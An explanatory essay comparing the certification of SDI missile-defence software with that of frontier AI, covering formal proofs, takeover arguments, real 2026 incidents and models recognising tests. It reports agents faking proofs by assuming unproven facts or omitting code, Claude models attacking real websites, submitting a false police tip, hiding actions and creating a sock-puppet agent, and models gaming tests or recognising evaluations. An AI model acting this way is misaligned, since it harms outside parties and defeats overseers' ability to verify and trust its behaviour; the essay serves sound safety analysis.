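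AI agents have also written new software along with its proofs. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes 77,700 lines of security software, nearly all of it written by agents. A human spent about six hours supervising the work on one encryption module, while a junior developer took about six weeks to write and prove a similar one. But for most of the modules, the proofs show only that the program will not hit a run-time error, such as reading past the end of a table, and not that it computes the right answer.

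Even that limited guarantee would have been valuable for SDI. For example, it would have ruled out a tracking program that stops working when a 1,001st object appears.

### Half a million lines in eleven days

Parnas also doubted that automatic programming "substantially different from what we do today" would become practical for real-time systems like SDI's. In May 2026 Jarred Sumner used Claude to translate Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from the language Zig to Rust. The original had 535,496 lines, and the work took 11 days. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, estimates that three engineers would have needed about a year. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once, at a cost of around $165,000. (Anthropic, which makes Claude, owns Bun.)

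GitHub similarly used Copilot to migrate the software that runs its Copilot coding agent to Rust. Stephen Toub, who led the project, described it in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (2026). Agents wrote most of the more than 800,000 lines in about 14.5 weeks, for roughly $120,000. No human read all of the code, according to Jovanović's *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (2026).

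Both teams had a large advantage over SDI's programmers, because the old program showed what the new one had to do. Bun also had about 60,000 tests, which made over a million checks. The new version passed all of them before Sumner adopted it, but it still had 19 known regressions, things that worked in the old version but not in the new one. In one, Claude had kept a necessary step inside a debugging check, as in the original. Rust removes such checks from the finished product, so the step disappeared there, although the debugging version still worked. Programmers fixed the regressions as they found them, which is the trial and error that Parnas said all large programs needed.

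### Which of Parnas's forecasts failed

Parnas wrote that he could not conceive of a convincing proof of "even a small portion" of the SDI software. That now looks wrong as a forecast about size, because an agent could probably write and prove a small, well-defined portion, such as an encrypted radio link, in days. He also thought that practical proof methods were limited to programs that do one thing at a time, but the xv6 proof covers eight processor cores sharing memory and a power failure at any moment. The rewrites overturn his skepticism about automatic programming for ordinary software, though neither is much evidence about software with the strict deadlines of a missile defense.

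Parnas spoke only of the next twenty years of research, and seL4's proof came after 24. Nobody has formally verified software close to the size of SDI's. The Fletcher study's upper estimate was ten million lines, about 1,500 times the size of the xv6 kernel. But the effort required is falling so fast that size is no longer a good reason to rule out proof in principle.

### A correct proof of the wrong thing

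The specification for the two-number program is incomplete because it does not require the result to be one of the two inputs. A program that always returned 99,999,999 would also meet it, since that is at least as large as any eight-digit number. A proof checker cannot detect the omission because it compares the program only with the specification as written, not as intended.

The agents in Philipp's project made a mistake like this in SSH, a standard method for logging in to other computers securely. A program makes the encryption keys by combining several values in a fixed order, and an agent swapped two of them. All the proofs still succeeded because nobody had specified the order. The first steps of a connection also worked, since they did not depend on those keys. The error appeared only in a realistic test, when the program exchanged encrypted data with OpenSSH, a widely used independent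 implementation. SDI's programmers could not run a comparable test, because the independent party their software had to deal with was the Soviet Union.

A theorem can even be true but useless. The xv6 researchers appeared to have a proof that files would survive a crash. Then an agent, asked whether the work was finished, pointed to a problem in its notes, which the researchers had not read in full. The theorem assumed that the computer started with a fresh disk after each crash, so there were no old files to lose. The researchers later proved the proper version.

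Agents also sometimes cheat. One of Philipp's agents told the prover to assume the facts it could not prove, then reported success. After Philipp forbade this, an agent left parts of the code out of the proof instead. Kan and colleagues' software automatically blocked the first trick and checked that no statement had disappeared or changed. A certifier therefore has to read a theorem's statement and assumptions carefully, even if nobody reads the proof.

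Writing a specification at least forces people to state their assumptions. To prove that the Patriot's range gate would stay on target, programmers would have had to name a maximum running time. If they had chosen eight hours, the proof would have succeeded but would not have protected the battery at Dhahran, which had been running for 100 hours. But officials could then have given crews the eight-hour limit instead of a vague warning.

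### Specifying "no catastrophe"

The main xv6 theorem concerns what appears on the screen. For example, if a user types the command "echo hello world", the system can only output "hello world" or one of a few listed error messages. Stating this precisely took about 4,600 lines of definitions, plus about 21,000 lines describing the processor. A system that prints nothing would also satisfy the theorem, so the researchers ran xv6 to check that it did print something.

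To prove that an AI model will not help anyone kill 1,000 people, a certifier would need a specification that connects the model's text output with deaths. The same instructions for growing a bacterium might help one reader make a vaccine and another make a weapon. Whether anyone dies depends on who reads the instructions, what equipment the reader has and what the police do, and nobody can specify all that as precisely as the workings of a processor.

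A certifier could choose a requirement that is easier to define, such as a ban on certain words. Someone might then prove that the model never produces those words, but it could still give the same dangerous advice in other words, refuse to explain an ordinary biology textbook, or never answer anything at all.

Specifying correct behavior is in one respect harder for a general-purpose AI model than it was for SDI. Once SDI's engineers assumed something about the attack, they could define success as destroying the warheads. With a general-purpose model, people disagree about which outputs are acceptable even when they know all the facts.

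### What people can prove about neural networks

A neural network with fixed weights is a mathematical function, so in principle people can prove things about it, as they can about any program. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues did this for a set of networks designed to help unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. Each network had 300 neurons and five inputs, such as the distance and speed of another aircraft. The researchers proved for dozens of the networks that if the other aircraft was straight ahead and approaching, the network would never report that there was no conflict.

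Each neuron in these networks either passes on a positive signal or outputs zero. With 300 neurons there are up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of these states, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, so the prover has to rule out huge groups of them at once. Newer tools can handle some image classifiers with more than 100 million weights, but they typically prove only that tiny changes to a particular image will not change its label. Frontier models are probably thousands of times larger, and certifiers need to know much more about them.

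Language models use a design called a transformer, which is harder to analyze. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues trained very small transformers to pick the largest of a few numbers, a task much like that of the program at the start of this section, and proved lower bounds on how often they were right. The shorter proofs depended on understanding how the network did the task, and small approximation errors added up and weakened the bounds. An ordinary program for this task needs only a few lines of proof. Nobody has a comparable proof that a frontier model will behave safely in general use.

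### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, proposes a way to get guarantees about what an AI system does without necessarily understanding everything inside it. The system would need three components:

- A world model, which is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect the world.
- A specification of which effects are acceptable.
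- A verifier, which produces a proof that anyone can check that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

For an AI system that controls an insulin pump, the world model would describe how a patient's blood sugar responds to insulin, food and exercise, including the uncertainties. The specification might require that the chance of dangerously low blood sugar on any day stay below one in a million. The verifier could check the controller once, or check each dose before the pump delivers it. Checking each dose is often easier because it requires a proof about one action rather than the whole network.

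Critics mainly object to the world model. Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof applies to a model of the world, not to the world itself, and that nobody can model the most worrying threats, such as engineered diseases, accurately enough for a strong guarantee. Even a detailed model would need measurements of the real situation that nobody could collect. This generalizes Parnas's objection about Soviet decoys. The xv6 researchers found an error even in the official model of their processor, a device that people had designed and documented themselves.

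Supporters answer that the model can allow for a wide range of possibilities instead of being exact, and that the system can switch to a simple backup if events depart from the model's predictions. That is a good answer for an insulin pump, which can fall back on a standard dose and call a doctor. It would not have worked for SDI, which could not safely pause during a nuclear attack. For a general AI assistant, the hardest cases are those where nobody notices the departure until after the harm is done.

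In 2024 Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency began a £59 million program on these ideas, led by Dalrymple and intended for narrow uses such as running power grids. But the clearest progress since then has been on the third component, because general-purpose AI has become so good at writing proofs. People still have to decide what to prove. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found their agents poor at inventing useful abstractions, and several times had to discard the agents' work and start again with a more precise goal.

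For now, it is easier to prove things about the software around an AI model than about the model itself. The xv6 theorem covers an unverified program running inside a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what the program can do. Whatever the program is, it cannot corrupt the kernel or change any files except those it already has open. This would be a useful guarantee for an AI agent whose inner workings nobody understands. But the theorem does not limit what the program prints on the screen, so an agent could still persuade a reader to do something harmful.

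## 2022 to 2026: which AI failures cannot be rehearsed

A sandbox can limit what an AI agent does to a computer, but certifiers also have to judge how the model will behave. Most of their evidence comes from tests and ordinary use. More than a billion people now use AI, and certifiers can learn a lot about some failures from that use and almost nothing about others.

Most AI failures are frequent, and somebody notices them. A model gets a date wrong or writes a program that crashes, and the user complains or tries again. Developers can collect thousands of such cases, retrain the model and check whether the error rate has fallen. Use also exposes mistakes that tests missed. *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor and published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection.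 The tool did well in validation but missed two-thirds of the cases in hospitals. The failure was serious, but researchers could measure it, and a hospital can switch such a tool off.

Other failures, including the most discussed one, an AI takeover, depend on conditions that testers cannot safely create. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the standard method of training AI models on people's ratings of their answers, defines a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots", and people are as unable to stop them as a private citizen is to stop the US military (lecture reported in Wells 2026, *Driverless*). Testers can build a mock company with fake servers and fake bank accounts and see whether a model tries to seize it. But a model that behaves well until it has a real chance of success would pass this test. To detect such a model, testers would have to give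 it that chance, and then they might be unable to stop it.

Whether a failure can be rehearsed depends on whether people could still respond afterward, not on how many it might hurt. Driverless cars can kill, but after each crash the company and the regulator can still count it and demand changes, whereas nobody could demand changes after a successful AI takeover.

### The first critical try

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave the best-known version of this argument in June 2022, in a long list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. In the edition that the institute, MIRI, now publishes, he writes that people have to get an AI's goals right on the "first critical try". By this he means the first time anyone runs a system so capable that a failure would be final. His argument runs roughly as follows:

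1. Developers will probably soon build AI systems far more capable than people.
2. If such a system has the wrong goals, it will kill everyone, and nobody will get to correct the mistake and try again.
3. Developers therefore have to learn how to give AI the right goals from weaker systems, whose failures people survive.
4. Some problems will first appear in systems that are already dangerous, and some repairs that worked on weaker systems will stop working.
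5. Developers have no methods that reliably carry over to dangerous systems, and competition will not let them wait until they do.

He concludes that the first critical try has to succeed, and that on the present course it will almost certainly fail.

If a failure would really be final, the attempt has to succeed. Whether it will succeed depends mostly on how well lessons from weaker systems apply to stronger ones.

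Yudkowsky's favorite example is an AI that deliberately behaves better than it otherwise would to deceive its programmers. A weak system cannot do this well, so the problem appears only at some later level of ability. He says that, knowing nothing else, we should guess that it appears about halfway through the sequence of problems. About half of the problems would then first appear when a system could already be hiding them, but the true share could be much lower or higher.

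Researchers could try to produce the dangerous problems early, in the laboratory. Yudkowsky accepts that this would help, provided they foresee all the problems, reproduce them, and find solutions that still work in the real case. If there were ten such problems and researchers had an independent 90 percent chance of handling each one, their chance of handling all ten would be about 35 percent. The chances are probably not independent, because one good method might solve several problems, and one wrong assumption might spoil several solutions.

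Yudkowsky asks for much less than the extremely high confidence that Parnas wanted. He writes that he would accept a very powerful AI with a less than 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people, and he thinks developers are not on course to manage even that. So McCarthy's reply about SDI, that perfection is not required, would not answer him. McCarthy's point that no principle rules out success would not answer him either, because Yudkowsky thinks people could solve the problem with a hundred years and unlimited retries.

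But Yudkowsky also claims more than the lack of a rehearsal can support. As with SDI's software, the lack of a rehearsal means only that nobody could tell a good system from a bad one beforehand. To show that nearly all very capable systems would be unsafe, he needs a further argument about goals. He argues that intelligence can serve almost any goal, and that an AI with almost any goal would have reasons to gather resources and keep people from interfering. The second point is plausible for a system that pursues one goal relentlessly, but it is much less clear that training produces such systems.

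Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, took the case to a wider public in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, with "anything remotely like current techniques" (quoted by Ethics Unwrapped, University of Texas). They compare the task to building a space probe, which engineers cannot reach for repairs after launch. NASA could trust its spacecraft software before launch partly because the physics was well known, but nobody has an equally reliable theory of how a trained model will behave when it gains new abilities. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) argues that the book treats open questions as settled.

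*The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), a summary of MIRI's position, argues that AI may spend little or no time near human ability before passing it. In Go, AI went within a year from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best. If general AI improved as abruptly, developers would have few intermediate systems to learn from. Go is well suited to rapid progress, though, because it has exact rules and a program can play against itself millions of times.

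### What weaker systems can teach

Within weeks, Christiano answered Yudkowsky's list in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022). He accepted the claim that the first critical try has to succeed but rejected the claim that nobody can learn from experiments and failures before it, and he complained that Yudkowsky often blurred the two.

Christiano expected developers to keep training their systems as ability gradually increased, so safety methods would not have to keep working across one enormous jump. He argued that before any AI could overpower humanity with exotic technology, other AIs would have done slightly less impressive things, and either caused harm in more ordinary ways or greatly sped up human research. A model might hide what it can do, but he thought training would work against this because it rewards impressive results. He also expected AI to become useful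 for safety research before it became dangerous.

He thought researchers could also study deception early. If they don't solve it, they may never notice the problems it hides. Solving it would let them study those problems, so the number of those problems matters less than Yudkowsky suggests.

The evidence since 2022 supports Christiano on this point. Anthropic has published case studies of AI agents altering records, hiding a code change and mislabeling a transcript. These are forms of deception, which was Yudkowsky's example, and they appeared in systems that people could still study and switch off. The case studies do not show that a solution found now will work on a much more capable model.

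Christiano also saw a weakness in his own position. Failures usually force people to solve technical problems, but companies can probably build valuable AI products without solving the problem of control, so nothing will force them to solve it in time. In missile defense, a customer who cared about the result at least had to worry that the software might not work. An AI developer can have software that works very well and satisfies hundreds of millions of users, and still not know whether it could control a model three generations later.

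### Christiano's warning of 2026

Small failures help only if people have time to act on what they learn. By November 2026 Christiano doubted that they would. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, he said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible.

In *Paul Christiano* (2026), an interview by Dwarkesh Patel, Christiano put the risk of an AI takeover over the next year nearer 10 percent than 1 percent, and significantly above 10 percent if developers took no precautions that slowed them down. A steady risk of about 21 percent a year would add up to even odds over three years, so his figures fit together reasonably well. They are still one expert's judgment, since there is no record of takeovers from which to measure a rate, just as nobody could measure the chance of an unknown flaw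 in SDI's software.

He has not withdrawn his earlier reply. In 2022 he thought AI might go from having a large impact to transforming the world within months, though years seemed more likely. He has since changed his view of how close that period is. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, reports his scenario of AI going from moderate effects to "superhuman" in a few months. In that scenario, a company that learned something important in the first month would have to change how it trained its models in the second.

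Christiano therefore wants developers to slow down now so that they can slow down later. His main reason is weak security. If a company stopped work on a model that looked dangerous, someone who had stolen its methods could continue the work. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports Christiano's claim that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got into both OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems. He wants the companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they fix their security, which he thinks could take six to 12 months. Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking for himself, and he admitted that few people share his view.

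The similar plan for SDI was to try building the software and be ready to abandon it, which made sense only if the government could stop. Christiano complains that AI companies do not yet meet that condition.

### Release in stages

Developers respond to the problem of the first critical try by reducing how much depends on any single try. OpenAI wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) that it wanted to deploy less powerful systems first to minimize "one shot to get it right" scenarios. Each release lets the company, its users and governments find mistakes while the stakes are fairly low. Anthropic similarly argues that once researchers identify a specific failure, such as an agent hiding a code change, they can measure similar failures and build safeguards against them. In earlier experiments, frontier models resorted to blackmail in invented scenarios, and Anthropic has since reported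 substantial progress against that behavior.

This approach has a good record so far. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document for colleagues at Anthropic, evhub (2025) calls most current language models "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about later ones. Both views can be right if today's models behave well partly because people can still check most of their work.

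Regional missile defenses became trustworthy in much the same way, through use and correction between attacks. But the corrected Patriot was still largely the same system in the next attack, whereas AI companies replace their models within months, usually with more capable ones. Yudkowsky warned that a problem suppressed by a first patch may return when the AI is more capable.

### Real websites

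In the summer of 2026, several safety tests turned into real incidents. On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that some of its most powerful models had gained unauthorized access to real systems during cybersecurity tests (Axios, *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, 2026). The testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing partner had left the connection live. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public library of Python software, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four separate runs.

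These tests were accidentally more realistic than planned. They were still hard to interpret, because a model that attacks a company after being told it is in a simulation might not do so otherwise. So Anthropic edited one transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real. Mythos 5 still attacked, although it acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm. Anthropic called the behavior misaligned but narrow. The models kept working on the exercise they had been given, sometimes tried to stop, and never hid what they had done. Anthropic thought such behavior was unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out a cyberattack.

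A test by the UK's AI Security Institute the same year was more troubling because a Claude agent did hide its actions. According to Christiano's account in *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026), the agent posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, and met resistance from the project's maintainer. It covered its tracks, created a second agent that posed as a user to vouch for the code, and broke into the maintainer's email.

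Anthropic's next report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, covered ordinary work as well as tests. On October 9, the company disclosed in it that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some that belonged to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic described the overall impact as minimal, and the tip ended up in spam. But the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune.

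On an imitation website, the same action would probably have looked like a correctly completed form, but it mattered here because the form went to detectives. Anthropic had released Haiku 4.5, a small model, the previous October, and nine months of public use had not prevented the failure. Long use gives good evidence about what people commonly ask a model to do, but much less about how an agent behaves when it meets an obstacle on an unfamiliar website.

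The delay is surprising because Anthropic, unlike the Patriot crews of 1991, had records. It eventually scanned 481 million transcripts for cases where models had reached the open internet. If ten of those transcripts contained an attack, a random sample of a million would have had about a 2 percent chance of including any of them. Automated monitors can scan every transcript, but someone first has to specify what they should look for.

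The repairs came faster. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a program that monitors for models trying to escape a test or unexpectedly obtaining internet access. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. In October the company also suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. However, cutting off the internet makes later tests safer but less realistic. An agent with permission to use the web could also submit a false tip without trying to escape.

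If AI could go from moderate to superhuman abilities in a few months, a two-month delay would use up much of the time for correction. A serious attempt to escape human control would probably be easier to notice than one false tip, unless the model was good at hiding it.

Yudkowsky's side sees the summer's incidents as a sign that the danger is getting closer. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, write that AI agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May and were hacking other companies by July, and that OpenAI admitted this only at the end of July. These incidents also fit Christiano's 2022 prediction that smaller failures would come first and people would live to study them. Both sides can claim the same events because their disagreement is about the next model.

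### Whether institutions set the pace

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, doubt that the decisive events will happen inside AI companies. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think the pace of its effects will depend on how fast people and organizations change. For example, AI may find new drugs very fast, but clinical trials still take years. Delays like this give people time to notice mistakes. In their view, many AI executives and some of the industry's strongest critics wrongly assume that a superintelligence would remove all such obstacles.

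They also see a growing gap between AI performance on tasks whose answers a computer can check and on open-ended tasks. Expert reviewers rejected the papers that frontier agents produced when asked to do open-ended AI research. A sudden jump in ability would probably require AI to do such research well, so the rejections are evidence against an imminent jump. The result covers only the models they tested, and they plan to repeat the trial regularly as models improve.

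Kapoor and colleagues' argument is strongest where an institution has to agree before AI can do anything, as when a hospital decides whether to buy a diagnostic tool. The companies that Claude attacked never agreed to let it in. Kapoor and colleagues can reply that this is why they want more resilience, which they call the most neglected defense against AI risks. Better security would have made a company harder for a model or a person to attack, and it would not depend on anyone having certified the model correctly.

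The disagreement is about how much more capable than people an AI would have to be before such defenses stopped working. Christiano thinks a very capable system could recruit human allies and play governments, companies and the public against one another. If officials then tried to shut it down, people might not know whether the government was responding to dangerous AI or abusing its power. The system would be attacking the institutions themselves, and their ordinary slowness would not protect them.

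### SDI and frontier AI compared

For a closer comparison, the table has a row for each of Parnas's six characteristics of battle-management software and OTA's seven reasons for trust, plus one for failures that copies of a system share. AI has separate columns for ordinary use and a takeover attempt because the answers differ so much between them.

| Condition | SDI | AI in ordinary use | AI takeover attempt |
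|---|---|---|---|
| **Predictable surroundings and targets** | No. The enemy would choose the decoys. | No. People ask for almost anything, and some want to do harm. | No. The AI would itself be the opponent. |
| **A network that engineers can predict** | No. The attacker would destroy parts of it. | Mostly, but a test meant to be offline was connected to the internet. | No. The AI might use computers that nobody had given it. |
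| **Realistic tests** | No. | Yes, for everyday tasks. | None that would be safe. |
| **Time for repair** | None during a half-hour attack. | Yes. Anthropic added a monitor after the summer incidents. | Before an attempt, but perhaps not after it. |
| **Freedom from hard deadlines** | No. | Usually. A slow answer rarely does harm. | No. People might have little time to respond. |
| **Few parts that change separately** | No. | No. Models, tools and websites all change. | No, for the same reason. |
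| **Long use, including abuse** | No. | Yes, by more than a billion people, though each model has a short record. | No. |
| **Cheap failures** | No. | Usually, but not when a hospital tool misses sepsis. | No. |
| **Stable requirements** | No. | No. Users keep finding new tasks. | The aim is stable, but nobody can specify it precisely. |
| **Experience with similar systems** | Only for the end of a missile's flight. | Yes, with earlier models. | Disputed between Christiano and Yudkowsky. |
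| **Simple design** | Unknown. | No. Nobody can read the rules off a model's learned weights. | No. |
| **Disciplined development** | Unknown. | Mixed. Anthropic found and used its records, but also found badly configured tests. | Mixed, for the same reason. |
| **Copies that fail independently** | Not if they share a program or a specification. | No. Copies of a model share every flaw. | No. All the copies might act together. |

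OTA considered extensive use the most important source of confidence, and AI in ordinary settings gets a great deal of it. Its failures there are also mostly minor, and there is time to fix them. A certifier can therefore reasonably trust a coding assistant whose design nobody understands, as long as someone checks its work. SDI had none of these advantages. In the takeover column, almost all of them are absent again, except the chance to make repairs beforehand.

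Shared flaws affect the two AI columns differently. If a model receives a billion requests a day and a flaw appears once in a million requests, it will show up about 1,000 times on the first day. Running many identical copies helps here, because some copy meets the problem early and one repair can fix them all. But some flaws might depend on something that happens everywhere at once, such as news that the company is about to shut the model down for good. Years of ordinary use could pass without testing for such a flaw, because no copy would show it until the event, when all of them might.

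A certifier who wants to rule out a takeover therefore has to rely on experiments with weaker models, mock-ups of dangerous situations, and limits on what the AI can reach. Mock-ups are useful only if the model behaves in them as it would in the real situation. In Toronto, Christiano said that AI systems can already detect when someone is testing them and adjust their behavior to what the evaluator appears to be looking for.

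## 2024 to 2026: AI models that recognize tests

An AI model may be able to tell a test from real use, and it may benefit from behaving differently during tests. Neither was true of missile defense software, which could not tell a simulated attack from a real one. A frontier model processes everything it is shown and has learned from a huge amount of text, including descriptions of AI tests. It may detect clues such as a company name that sounds invented or an oddly convenient chance to misbehave. Training also rewards a model for what it does when it is being graded, so even a model that isn't hostile can learn to be more careful in situations that look graded. A model can also be less careful in a test if it treats the test as a game in which nobody gets hurt.

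Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested. Signs appeared in 2024, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus had to find one sentence hidden in a long text and suggested that somebody had put it there "as a joke or to test if I was paying attention". The next year, Claude Sonnet 4.5 told its testers that it thought they were testing it and that it would prefer them to be honest about this, as Nolan (2025) reported in *‘I think you’re testing me’*.

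### Volkswagen's diesel cars

Ordinary software can also detect tests if its programmers want it to. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen had put such software in its diesel cars. Official emissions tests took place in a laboratory, where the car ran on rollers through a fixed pattern of speeds and nobody turned the steering wheel. When the software detected these conditions, it ran the pollution controls fully. On the road it cut them back, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

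Regulators had certified these cars for years. The regulators' laboratory measurements were accurate, and more laboratory tests would have given the same passing results. Researchers at West Virginia University found the difference between laboratory and road emissions by putting measuring equipment in the cars and driving them on ordinary roads. Volkswagen explained the findings away for more than a year, and admitted what the software did only after regulators threatened to withhold approval for its next models.

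Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software to cheat emissions tests, so investigators could look for the code and the people responsible. An AI developer could unintentionally produce a model that behaves differently when tested, with no line of code to find. Measuring a system in ordinary use, as road tests do for cars, is also less help with the worst AI failures. A diesel car pollutes every day, but if a model would misbehave only in some rare situation, that situation may never arise while anyone is measuring.

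### How well models recognize tests

The first systematic measurement came from Needham and colleagues in 2025. They collected 1,000 transcripts of AI models at work, some from tests and some from real use, and asked nine frontier models which were which. If you pick one test and one real conversation at random, a model that is only guessing will rate the test as more test-like 50 percent of the time. The best model managed 83 percent, and 95 percent when the transcripts showed agents carrying out tasks. (These figures measure how well a model ranks pairs. A score of 83 percent does not mean that it recognizes 83 percent of tests.)

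*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) repeated the measurement with newer models and 746 transcripts. Different models respond best to different questions, so the researchers chose up to five for each model from a list of 20. One question was whether anybody would be harmed in the real world if the answer were subtly wrong. The 12 models scored from 76 to 89 percent, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest. Within each company's family, the newest model did best. For example, Google's scores rose from 76 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 87 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

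Models also mistake real use for tests. In a side experiment that used only real coding sessions, six models answered "test" about half the time. This is mildly reassuring, because a model that behaved well whenever it suspected a test would also behave well in much of its real use. But newer models are getting better at telling the two apart, so it would be strange to rely on this confusion.

Asking a model whether it is being tested probably gives an upper limit on how often it notices by itself, provided that it answers honestly, which nobody has checked. Counting how often it mentions a test unprompted gives a lower limit. Developers mostly use this second method in their system cards, the technical reports they publish with new models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives results from OpenAI's own tests and from Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception.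 Anthropic has also looked for signs of recognition inside its models. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), Anthropic's newest system card counts the test transcripts in which those signs appear to have affected what the model chose to do.

| Model | Where researchers looked | Share with signs of recognition |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Written reasoning in replayed coding tasks | 2.8% |
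| GPT-6 Astra | Written reasoning in replayed coding tasks | 9.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | Written reasoning in Apollo's tests, high effort | 27.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Written reasoning in Apollo's tests, high effort | 41.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Written reasoning in Apollo's tests, maximum effort | 50.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Internal signs in Anthropic's audits | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Internal signs in Anthropic's audits | 43% |

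The three groups of figures measure different things, so they do not show that Mythos 5.2 is less aware of tests than GPT-6 Astra. Within each group, the newer model shows more signs of recognizing tests.

The evidence that frontier models can recognize many tests is strong, because several research groups have found this ability with different methods and in models from every leading company. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 called the rates of recognition significant and acknowledged that the models do not always mention it when they recognize a test.

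### Whether recognition changes behavior

If a model recognized every test but behaved exactly as it does in real use, the tests would still be good evidence. The evidence on whether models behave differently when they recognize a test is more mixed.

In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research trained models to avoid covert behavior, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding a mistake. After the training, the models did this far less often in tests, but they mentioned more often that they were being tested. The researchers also found that models behaved covertly less often when their reasoning treated the situation as a test. So some of the improvement may have come from the models recognizing the tests.

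A small experiment in November 2026 found a larger effect. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a task that tempts a model to take a forbidden shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34 percent of runs, but in 7 percent when the instructions began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behavior. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line lowered the rate only from 57 to 53 percent. The experiment covered one task and took a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

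*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), from OpenAI, reports a result that seems to point the other way. All six models studied responded worse to a warning or a restriction in the middle of a long agent task when they were being tested than in comparable real work. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. But telling it what the test was for changed the results a lot, and telling it a false purpose changed them in the opposite direction. The gap was largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrong. For instance, a model that thinks a test is measuring persistence might push past a warning that it would respect in real work.

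The two findings are more compatible than they first appear. The line that made Fable 5.2 behave better also described what the benchmark measured, and Hsu and Arnesen's work suggests that this description produced the improvement.

A model that recognizes a test of its abilities can also make the result misleading. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model worked out which test it was taking and obtained the answers instead of researching them. In tests of dangerous abilities, the worry is instead that a model could look safer by deliberately doing badly. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) considers evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance together when it assesses whether the model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons.

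So recognition can change what some models do in some tests. It is still unclear how much it changes behavior in general, and in which direction. cheema complains that Anthropic's latest card does little to settle this. The 43 percent figure indicates that recognition influenced a choice, but that choice could be anything from remarking on the test to refusing a harmful order. A certifier would want to know which choice it was.

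### What a recognized test is worth

If a model passes 3,000 tests without a failure, the 3/n rule puts the 95 percent upper bound on its failure rate at 0.1 percent. But if the model recognized 90 percent of them as tests, it may have behaved differently in those than it would in real use. Only the other 300 then count as evidence, and the bound rises to 1 percent. For an agent that carries out a million tasks a day, the upper bound goes from 1,000 failures a day to 10,000.

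More generally, if the model recognizes a share r of n tests, the bound is about

3 / (n × (1 − r)).

If the model recognizes half the tests, the bound only doubles. If it recognizes 99 percent, 30 tests are left and the bound is almost 10 percent. If it recognizes all of them, there is no bound.

Running ten times as many tests, which is often cheap, would make up for the loss only if the tests that the model fails to recognize are a fair sample of real use, and they probably aren't. Extreme situations are rare in real life, so they look artificial and are easier for the model to recognize as tests. The 300 tests left may all be everyday tasks, which would give the certifier no evidence about the emergencies it cares about most.

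Anthropic had this problem with Claude Haiku 4.5, the model that later sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. One set of tests used three stories that gave the model chances to commit blackmail, attempt murder and frame someone for a crime. In all three, the model often said that it was being tested. Anthropic said it was withholding the full results because it did not trust them to show how the model would behave in a real emergency (quoted in Willison, 2025). Because the tests were all variants of the same three stories, Anthropic also expected that the model recognized many of them without saying so.

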